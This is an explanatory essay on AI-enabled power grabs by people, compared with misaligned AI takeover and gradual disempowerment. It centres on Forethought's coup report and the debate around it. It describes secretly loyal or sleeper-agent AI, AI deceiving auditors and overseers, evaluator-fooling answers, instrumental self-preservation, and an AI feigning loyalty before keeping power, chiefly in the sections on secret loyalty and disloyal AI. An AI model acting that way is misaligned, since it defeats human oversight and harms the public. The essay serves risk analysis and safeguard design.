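# AI-enabled power grabs by people: a third path between sudden AI takeover and gradual loss of human control?

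## Up to early 2025: sudden takeover and gradual erosion

An AI-enabled power grab is a deliberate, illegitimate seizure of power by one person or a small group, in which artificial intelligence (AI) does work that once took many human supporters. Until early 2025, most writers on catastrophic risk from AI focused on other dangers, either a takeover by AI systems with goals of their own or, in a newer line of work, a slow loss of human influence that nobody plans. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought described at length how a few people could seize power with obedient AI, and much of the debate since then has been about how their scenario relates to the two older ones. Both older scenarios end in an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction or through an irreversible collapse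 or loss of control.

An AI system is aligned, in the usual technical sense, if it behaves as its designers intend. Misalignment is a fault in a system's objectives that leads it to do, often very competently, something its designers did not intend. Power-seeking is active effort to gain or keep power. Power here means anything useful for a wide range of goals, such as money, computing resources or political influence. In a coup, a small group illegally seizes control of a state, usually by using or threatening force. Backsliding is the removal of checks on a leader's power from within the political system, as when an elected president packs the courts.

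This notion of alignment is morally neutral. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes only in passing that designers' intentions might not be good. By his standard, an AI that faithfully helps its maker overthrow a government is aligned. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use a looser definition that could classify the same AI as misaligned. They count a system as misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

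### Misaligned takeover

Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, broke the takeover argument into six claims about the years up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it.

The chain begins when developers become able to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. Companies and governments then have strong incentives to build them, mainly because so much useful work requires this kind of planning.

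The next step in the argument is that AI systems could end up with the wrong goals. Carlsmith claims that it will be much harder to build capable systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways systems can acquire the wrong goals. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making them right more often. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

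An AI can be misaligned and harmful without threatening humanity's whole future. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. Instrumental convergence could make misalignment more dangerous. This is the idea that some intermediate goals will usually help a planning system, whatever its final goal. They include staying in operation, keeping its objectives unchanged, improving its abilities and acquiring resources. When OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek, both learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although their rewards depended only on who saw whom. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the leading arguments that alignment is hard and that misaligned systems will seek power both rely on instrumental convergence.

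Carlsmith responds to the objection that plenty of intelligent humans show no great hunger for power by arguing that this depends on how hard power is to get. Most people will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, and a very capable AI might gain power that easily. He still treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, and names it as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

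A system with bad goals still needs an opportunity to act on them. Bengio and colleagues say this depends on how critical the infrastructure around it is, what channels it has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do. Competition pushes firms and governments to deploy systems in more critical settings, with more channels and broader permissions. In Carlsmith's chain, some deployed systems then encounter circumstances in which they seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars in damage. They might copy themselves, hack into other computers, deceive their overseers or manipulate politics. People fail to correct them, and the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. Carlsmith put the probability of all this by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

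The label "sudden takeover" fits older stories about a single superintelligence better than it fits Carlsmith's argument, though critics and sympathisers tend to apply it to both. He says he is less concerned than some about explosive jumps in capability or one actor dominating the world, and his argument allows for many AI systems collectively disempowering humanity. The argument depends on those systems being adversaries, unlike nuclear contamination, which he writes is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

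Even a successful AI takeover may disempower people only partly. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three outcomes: domination, in which AI holds illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a whole loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

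### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that this literature had focused on one type of disaster. She calls it decisive risk, the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that lead to human extinction or to an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Her standard example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only aim is to make paperclips. It takes over the world's resources and gets rid of the people who might switch it off. Accumulative risk, by contrast, arises when smaller, less severe disruptions build up and together weaken "systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

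Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complex whole affect one another, to explain how small harms could add up to a collapse. In the decisive case, trouble from a single source spreads unchecked to every part of society. In the accumulative case, many different AI systems each disturb some part of the economy, politics or the military, and these disturbances spread between the parts and reinforce one another. In one of her examples, governments step up AI surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time. Some local recoveries happen along the way, but society as a whole gradually loses its ability to correct itself, until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

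Her example, "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040 and named after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made public argument almost impossible. The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people are too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

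The scenario is a thought experiment, and its percentages are illustrative. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test whether risks compound in this way. She also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse could become global, but a weaker reason to think nobody could ever rebuild.

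### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) described a slow loss of control that needs no collapse or triggering event. It concerns large social systems, above all the economy, culture and the state. It extends the term "alignment" to these systems, calling an institution aligned to the degree that it produces what people want. It argues that today's institutions are fairly well aligned for two reasons. People steer them explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also cannot run without human labour and thought, which implicitly keeps them aligned. This implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Both kinds of control weaken together as AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people.

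In the economy, for example, people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so businesses have a reason to supply it. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that labour's share of output had stayed near 60% for over a century. Earlier machines didn't break this cycle because they took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to know what to calculate. AI may take over both. Wages would then fall, strikes would lose their force, and household spending would shrink as a share of the economy. Firms that insist on human oversight would fall behind those that drop it, and people would stop training for work they expect machines to do. In a milder version, everyone may grow richer while a rising share of economic activity serves no human purpose. In a harsher version, AI-run businesses would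 outbid people for land and energy until necessities became unaffordable.

Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture. They treat ideas and customs as things that compete to spread from person to person. Harmful ones have often spread well, but the damage was limited because a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Once AI can produce, pass on and even consume cultural material, an ideology can spread without healthy human followers. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the case shows a cultural pattern spreading partly because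 machines reproduce it easily, though much of the spread came from people who found it entertaining.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and historians such as Charles Tilly have traced the growth of political rights to that need. The best evidence that this need matters comes from states funded by oil or similar revenue, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to run the security services, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows the ruler. If AI systems generate the revenue, do the policing and draft the laws, these restraints disappear. Elections might continue, but politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and the authorities could easily predict and prevent protests.

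Kulveit and colleagues expect failing institutions to weaken healthy ones rather than be rescued by them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Remedies can also backfire. Taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income would repair household budgets, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Regulating AI-generated culture to protect people from manipulation would give officials a great deal of control over what the public hears, including what it hears about them.

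Every step in this scenario follows from somebody's ordinary incentives, and each AI system may be doing exactly what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. This view breaks with Carlsmith, who wrote that he would feel "substantially better" about the situation if that alignment problem had a solution.

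### Where a seizure of power by people fits

Neither gradual account includes a person or group that sets out to take over a state using AI. Kasirzadeh comes close. In her 2040 scenario, a handful of technology conglomerates hold most of the AI capability, governments spy on their citizens, and someone must have planned the attack on the power grids. But she does not say who planned it, and the attack leads to general ruin that leaves nobody in power. She closes by allowing that there may be causal pathways to catastrophe besides the two she compares.

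In one sentence of their chapter on the economy, Kulveit and colleagues note that existing debate often focuses on AI concentrating power among a small group of people. They then turn to the possibility that power passes to AI systems. When they list deliberate misuse among the familiar risks, their examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. They mention coups in the chapter on the state, but as a threat that keeps rulers from the worst abuses. In the same chapter, they write that AI officials, if their masters can control them, will not build their own power bases or defy orders on grounds of conscience, and that a state that needs its citizens less has less to lose by rolling back their liberties. This is close to a description of backsliding, except that they attribute it to "the state" rather than any leader. Later they say that the process requires no deliberate "power-grab by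 AI systems", which leaves open what people might do.

Yet a soldier who can refuse orders is an obstacle to both a plotter and a sitting ruler, so replacing the soldier with an obedient machine helps both. Kulveit and colleagues examined how this replacement would affect the relationship between states and citizens, and the Forethought researchers later examined how it would help a plotter.

The omission is partly due to how these writers defined their subject. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment under one heading and classes the intent behind them as "unintentional", which rules out a conspiracy by definition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both accounts more broadly for neglecting human agency and conflict.

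Bales opens his 2024 paper on AI takeover by noting that a group of humans could use AI to seize power and disempower everyone else, but he then sets this possibility aside to concentrate on AI systems that seize power themselves. The possibility fits awkwardly into his categories. He says much of the takeover literature centres on disenfranchisement, which requires humanity as a whole to lose its influence over civilisation. By his definition, even the whims of a single human dictator count as human influence, so a coup could put almost everyone on Earth under illegitimate rule without disenfranchising humanity.

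## April 2025: how a small group could use AI to seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, applies Kulveit and colleagues' point about dependence on other people to coup plotters. Coups are hard because a plotter has to win over soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do those people's work, so whoever controlled the AI would no longer need them. The report names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as most likely to take advantage of this.

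Partial automation would not have this effect, because a leader would still need people to work alongside the machines, and those people could refuse. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson describes "a bit of a phase shift" at the point where AI can fully replace soldiers and officials.

The argument assumes AI far beyond anything that existed in April 2025. These systems would outperform top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking. They could also control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought estimates that if such AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. Each copy would work around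 the clock and might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. These are rough extrapolations, but the argument requires only enough AI labour to replace the people a ruler relies on.

### Singular loyalty

An AI workforce has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys one or a few leaders over the law and institutions. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, since many people will want government and military AI to follow the law. But leaders can use their legitimate authority to press for AI that obeys them. In one of the report's examples, a military facing a dangerous rival rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The makers train these robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

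The military AI of 2025 followed instructions, and its human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. A robot that replaced the operator would sometimes have to refuse an order that a commander insisted was legal, and officers may not trust a machine with that judgement. The law may also be unclear. In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says he is not confident that the US Constitution, read line by line, forbids a robot army loyal to the president, although he thinks such an army would go against its clear intention.

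In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought over who sets the limits on military AI. Anthropic's contracts banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, wanted AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, he gave Anthropic three days in late February to accept, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered it removed within 180 days.

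A federal appeals court upheld the decision 2–1 on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

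This dispute is evidence only about how much a supplier's own rules can restrain a government. Nobody in it asked for AI that puts one leader above the law, and "any lawful use" is itself a legal limit. Forethought had counted contract terms among the safeguards that a government cannot remove on its own. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could drop the company and punish it as a warning to others. The Pentagon also worried about who controls military AI. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

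### Secret loyalty

A secretly loyal AI system advances the interests of one person or group while appearing to serve everyone it should. An official or a foreign power might create one, but Forethought worries most about the head of a leading AI company. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, that hundreds of people help develop a major model, and that some of them might notice tampering and report it. If AI takes over their research, the head of the company no longer needs their cooperation. Each generation of AI would also help to build the next, so a hidden loyalty could spread from a company's internal systems to those that governments and armies later buy.

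In April 2025 this was mostly a forecast. Researchers had demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but Forethought described AI deception at the time as basic and easy to discover. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that simple secret loyalties are already possible in openly available models and urges researchers to prioritise defences.

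Defenders have some advantages. Few people have both the motive and the access to give a model a hidden loyalty, so auditors can check how the model treats each of them. A plotter also has to give the order, and a person's instructions are easier to monitor than the reasoning of a very capable AI. A plotter who is caught will probably lose the access needed to try again. Since one plotter is unlikely to have compromised every AI company, a government can buy models from several companies and have the models check one another's work.

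These advantages are weakest in the case that worries Forethought most. If one company has far better AI than its rivals, nobody else has AI good enough to check its models. If the culprit runs that company, the monitors are also the culprit's employees. Foreign intelligence services are also hard to prosecute or keep out permanently.

### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means a few people can use far stronger AI than anyone else has. If everyone had equally good AI, rival groups could keep one another in check. Forethought expects fewer developers to have the strongest AI, and fewer people within each developer to have access to it. Rising costs could drive some developers out, the first to automate its research could get far ahead of the others, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. Inside a company, executives could deny staff the most dangerous capabilities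 while exempting themselves, and researchers whose jobs AI had taken over would no longer need access.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that developers will use their most advanced systems in-house first and may keep some there permanently. They warn that power could build up inside a company without outsiders noticing.

A small example came in April 2026, when Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. For a while, Anthropic and these partners had a capability that nobody else could use. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated from public evidence that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less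 clear.

The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. At the end of 2026 the best openly available models, which were Chinese, were some months behind the leaders. At the current pace, these gaps look too short for anyone to use them to take over a country. But Forethought had warned that once AI speeds up its own development, a few months' lead could become an enormous difference in capability.

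Outsiders also have trouble telling how big the gap is. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got unusually deep access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A company can have ordinary commercial reasons for such secrecy, but outsiders would find it hard to tell those from worse ones.

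The forecast about costs has held up less well. Forethought cited an estimate that by the start of 2027 the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars, which only a few organisations could afford. In an older forecast, CNAS, a Washington think tank, also expected rising costs to leave only a handful of developers at the frontier. But it said the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about a thousandfold every five years, so others would catch up quickly.

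Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He adds that public estimates have typically been too high, and that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capability. The price of a single training run may therefore exclude fewer rivals than Forethought expected.

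The frontier is still hard to join. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a newcomer cannot simply buy a lead based on unpublished algorithms. Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers together probably used under half of the world's AI computing power, but that their share could grow much larger within a few years. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a demanding science benchmark that Forethought used as a yardstick. In December 2026, the strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the top of the field hasn't shrunk to one developer or opened up much.

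### Project Prometheus

Each of these risks makes the others worse. A company head with an openly obedient AI workforce could order it to make later systems secretly loyal. Exclusive access to the best AI would give a leader better advice on getting obedient systems adopted, and would leave outside auditors outmatched. Secretly loyal systems could help their master more than anyone else, which is a form of exclusive access.

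Forethought combines all three in a fictional case set in 2030. The US government merges frontier AI development into a single body, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. The merger removes rival developers, the outsiders best able to judge the project's work. Once AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers, who might have objected or raised the alarm, with AI systems that answer only to him. He then begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons. With no human adviser to talk him out of it, he follows the suggestion of an AI that only he can use and orders that all future systems be secretly loyal to him.

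Independent testers, the next check, examine the systems rigorously but find nothing, because the project has advanced beyond everyone else's expertise. The military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks, all loyal to Reeves, replacing soldiers who could have refused an illegal order. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House. Military leaders cannot override his orders, and Reeves declares himself head of state, promising a "more rational governance structure".

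Reeves seizes power opportunistically. A government decision made in the name of national security removes the first check, and he decides to secure the systems' loyalty only after he already has the means. Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power would be similar opportunists, which is one reason it thinks safeguards such as audits and shared access could help. Reeves also benefits in the story because all the technology works and nobody finds out in time.

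Reeves's coup is only one of the routes that Forethought describes. Most of the military routes require armed forces that have already deployed autonomous weapons. Whoever controls these weapons, whether through the chain of command, a hidden loyalty or hacking, no longer needs the consent of soldiers. The exception is a new force that machines build quickly and in secret, which would not need an existing army or a human workforce. Conventional routes don't need robot soldiers. There were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, mostly outside mature democracies, and some needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene. Backsliding has been the greater danger in established democracies, and Davidson's clearest example is Venezuela. AI could speed it up by replacing civil servants who resist and giving a government enough labour to watch its critics and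 enforce the law selectively against them.

### Doubts and Davidson's estimate

Armed forces have good reason to be wary of weapons that might turn on their own government. Forethought accepts that they will be cautious, but expects competition between countries to rush them, especially in a crisis. It also points out that a coup would not require a fully automated army.

Davidson sounds less certain about company-led coups. He told AXRP that a real military will use hundreds of specialised systems rather than copies of one robot, and that it already takes precautions against foreign spies. Keeping all those systems under one company's control might be impossible. A head of state has an easier task because a president can openly claim authority over military AI. Davidson therefore considers China and Russia especially exposed, because their leaders already face few checks on their power.

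Competition between AI developers may protect better than military caution. Davidson thinks that even two separate companies would provide much of the benefit, because each could audit the other's models and a military could use both. Forethought replies that the risk remains serious with several companies, and that competition may not last if the first company to automate AI research gets far ahead. Davidson adds that companies could find it hard to refuse if a government demanded AI without safeguards from all of them. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that worry more concrete, although Anthropic did refuse.

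All of this requires AI as capable as Forethought assumed. Forethought acknowledged broad disagreement about whether and when AI would reach that level, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years, and considered that likely enough to prepare for. The assumption that AI could replace AI researchers has since become easier to accept. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described AI systems as beginning to automate more of their own development. Kaplan wrote in December that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and Reeves removes that oversight when he replaces his researchers. Fully replacing soldiers with robots is a separate problem, which Forethought said would require significant technological progress.

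Davidson told AXRP that he puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, about the same as his figure for a takeover by AI, though he called the number "very made up". He thinks it likely that a very small number of companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders will want somewhat more power. He suggested about a 40% chance that any of them would take a truly outrageous step, and about 40% that the attempt would work. Multiplying those gives 16%, and he wondered whether the total should be higher, since either a company or a head of state could attempt a coup. The host of The Cognitive Revolution reports his estimate as roughly 10% over the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% without AI. No past coup involved anything like the AI in question, so these estimates rest on one researcher's judgement.

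## 2025 and 2026: a power grab by people compared with a takeover by AI

Davidson considers AI-enabled coups about as important a risk as a takeover by AI, and thinks the two would happen in much the same way. When he announced the Forethought report on the discussion site LessWrong in April 2025, he described both as starting with humanity developing superhuman AI. In a takeover by AI, the AI is misaligned and power-seeking and seizes power for itself, whereas in an AI-enabled coup a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them.

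A power grab by people and a takeover by AI differ in whom the AI serves. The same skills in hacking, weapons design and political strategy would let an AI defeat a government whether it acts for itself or on someone's orders. Davidson suggests that people who worry about takeover by misaligned AI should work through detailed coup scenarios, because there is a large literature about real coups.

An AI that is aligned in the technical sense reliably does what its operators intend. It would not seize power for itself, but it would still seize power for an operator who asked. Better alignment might even encourage plotters, because they would have less reason to fear that the AI would betray them.

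Developers could instead train AI to refuse such orders. In the discussion of Davidson's announcement, one commenter objected that people might be unable to correct an AI with firm values if those values turned out to be bad, and preferred AI whose goals people can adjust. A second commenter replied that developers already train models to refuse to help build a bomb, and that refusing to help with a coup is a natural extension of this. But this training shapes models' values more and more as they face more elaborate attempts to subvert them, and the second commenter thought it would eventually become unsafe unless developers got better at instilling good values.

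### When the coup leader's AI is disloyal

A coup leader could also be wrong about whom the AI serves. Finnveden points out that plotters have to trust their AI to seize power and cannot easily use people to control it, because most people would oppose the plan. An AI only pretending to be loyal could help with the coup and then keep power for itself. It could also leave the leader in office as long as a human figurehead was useful, for example in dealing with other countries.

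Preparations for a coup would make it easier for AI to take over. A plotter might train AI to hide its loyalties and pass audits, put one company's systems throughout the armed forces, and carry out plans that no independent person had checked. In Forethought's story of Project Prometheus, an AI adviser suggests the secret loyalty to Reeves, who cannot tell whether the adviser has purposes of its own. Misaligned AI might even start the power grab by offering ambitious people chances to gain power, increasing its own influence each time.

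Finnveden asks what to call a coup that will almost certainly leave AI in charge, though its leader believes it won't. Under the definitions used here, such a coup begins as a power grab and ends as a misaligned takeover. Another LessWrong commenter doubted that the two are ever fully distinct, arguing that any human who took over the world would depend on AI to observe, decide and act, and that any AI that took over would have started out inside a human organisation.

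### Which takeover would be worse

*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), which came out three months before the report, compares what the winners of each kind of takeover might do with their power. It is about control of the whole world, while the report deals with a single country. But Davidson thinks a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in AI, might be the best first step towards world domination. In Forethought's edited version, he leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

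Davidson first compares an average person with an average AI. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness, and everyday life still does, since nobody can read another person's thoughts or watch them constantly. Developers can monitor an AI much more closely and try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson found the models of the time kinder, more patient and more honest than people, and expected later models to remain better than people by human moral standards. He was unsure how often training would accidentally reward a superhuman AI for deceiving its overseers.

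An average AI would not take over the world, however, so a takeover is evidence about the values of whoever carried it out. Davidson expects AI values to be better than human values on average but much harder to predict, so very bad values are more likely in AI. Suppose, for illustration, that values are scored on a scale where higher is better, and that the scores follow bell curves. Human scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AI scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and only those below −2 seize power. The people who seize power then average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6, even though the typical AI has better values than the typical person.

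Davidson thinks this picture is too simple. Whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it is corrigible, meaning it accepts human control and correction, and only partly on how good its goals are. An AI with kind goals but no respect for human control might take over to pursue them. A takeover would therefore show that training for corrigibility had failed, though training in good values might have partly worked. Even so, he thinks this evidence should make people more worried about AI takeover than comparing averages would.

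People vary enormously in how moral they are, and Davidson expects anyone willing to seize the world to be self-obsessed and quite possibly vengeful or sadistic. He considers these traits less likely in AI, though he acknowledges that a secure ruler of a very rich world would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat people. He also gives a lot of weight to competence, because an AI able to take over would probably avoid enormous blunders, such as mishandling threats, that a human ruler might make by not following AI advice.

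Davidson's main doubt about his own argument is how future AI will be trained. It may learn mostly from tasks such as programming, with software scoring the results, which rewards getting things done rather than kindness. AI trained this way might fill the future with activity that has little value for people. He suggests training programming agents in virtual companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how they behave.

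Commenters under the LessWrong version thought this problem was more serious than Davidson did. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who posts as evhub, accepted Davidson's conclusion only if alignment is easy, and expected that rewarding AI for results would make alignment much harder. Davidson asked whether that would make a takeover worse or only more likely. The reply was that it would do both, because the difficulty of alignment also affects what values the AI ends up with.

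Other commenters did not accept the good behaviour of existing models as evidence, because a capable AI that wanted power for any purpose would behave well in training, without revealing its goals, until it had a chance to take over. Davidson's argument assumes that AI will at least care about things people recognise, because people and AI divide the world into similar concepts. But even a recognisable goal can be terrible, and training often produces goals that nobody intended, as with the agent that went to the coin's old location.

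Much of the remaining dispute was about extinction. One commenter argued that hardly any human wants humanity dead, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals could easily kill everyone. Another answered that rulers have always needed other people, as even Hitler needed supporters, but that a dictator who could replace people with AI might kill nearly everyone. This extends Forethought's point about dependence on others from how rulers win power to how they use it. The reply was that people mostly want things from other people, whether love or fear, and that survivors would at least have some chance of a better future.

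Some commenters thought the world could recover more easily from a human ruler than from an AI, because a human might die or have a change of heart. A sceptic replied that such a ruler would ask AI how to make the regime permanent. Another argument for preferring a human takeover was that few power-seekers care about other galaxies, so a dictator's cruelty might stay local. But a dictator who wanted to live as long as possible could send out machines to collect all the matter and energy within reach.

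Davidson's conclusion is strongest if alignment partly succeeds, so that AI has fairly decent values but does not accept control. If training leaves the AI's goals close to random, extinction becomes much more likely, and a human ruler looks less bad than an AI takeover.

### If human takeover were a tenth as bad

Davidson argued in his announcement that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, preventing it would deserve more effort because so few people were working on it. A critic replied that, on this assumption, a human takeover might be good news, because it would end the race between developers that causes most of the risk of AI takeover, and so would often prevent something ten times worse.

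The dispute depends on how much of any increase in the chance of human takeover replaces AI takeover, and how much replaces futures with no takeover. As an illustration, if AI takeover has a harm of 100 units, human takeover 10 and no takeover 0, a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of human takeover adds 1 unit of expected harm from human takeover. If 30% of that increase replaces AI takeover, the chance of AI takeover falls by 3 points, which saves 3 units, and total expected harm falls by 2 units. If only 5% replaces AI takeover, the saving is half a unit, and total expected harm rises by half a unit. Total expected harm stays the same if 10% of the increase replaces AI takeover.

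The critic assumed that human takeover would replace the other outcomes in proportion to their likelihood. In that case, human takeover lowers expected harm if the chance of AI takeover is above 10%, and the critic thought most people who had studied the subject put it higher than that. Davidson's own estimate is about 10%, so a small change in the assumptions could reverse the conclusion.

Finnveden, who co-wrote the report, signed the main reply, which disputed the assumption of proportionality. He argued that if AI could have kept power but handed it to the coup leader, alignment was probably going well. A misaligned takeover would then have been unlikely even without the coup, so the coup mostly replaced a future in which nobody took over.

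Another commenter doubted that a coup would make AI takeover much less likely, arguing that countries would probably keep racing one another and that the new ruler might still be useful to misaligned AI. The commenter added that a society that failed to prevent a coup had probably also neglected alignment, since audits and good security help with both. Finnveden replied that a country with a big lead could soon end the international race, but conceded that this would not work if the race was close.

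AI could still take over after a human takeover. If this happened in one case in five, the average harm of a human takeover would rise from 10 units to 28. Extra risk of human takeover would then reduce expected harm only if more than 28% of it replaced risk of AI takeover.

Nobody knows these percentages, and the calculation is most useful for judging particular safeguards. Finnveden agreed that anyone who accepts the one-tenth figure has to check how each measure against coups affects the chance of AI takeover. On that figure, a measure that cuts the chance of human takeover by one percentage point does more harm than good if it raises the chance of AI takeover by more than a tenth of a point. If the two takeovers are equally bad, the measure does more harm than good only if it raises the chance of AI takeover by more than a full point.

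### Safeguards against both

Forethought wants developers to require their AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups, evade security or plant hidden loyalties. It also drafted candidate rules for military, hacking, AI research and general strategic work, with advice on ambiguous cases. Clear rules for military and government systems leave less room for misuse by people and for power-seeking by misaligned AI. But a rule restrains only an AI that has learned to follow it, so rules alone protect less against misalignment than against misuse by people.

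Some developers have published rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, tells the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. This instruction rests on the same argument as Forethought's, comparing Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation past rulers needed. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable and whether the people involved are acting openly. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is more general and rules out using OpenAI's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

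Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. Someone plotting a power grab from inside a company would look for a model without such rules. For testing and internal work, developers can train "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. One commenter on Davidson's announcement suggested never making them. Someone replied that this was plausible and proposed that developers make unrestricted versions only for particular tests and delete them afterwards.

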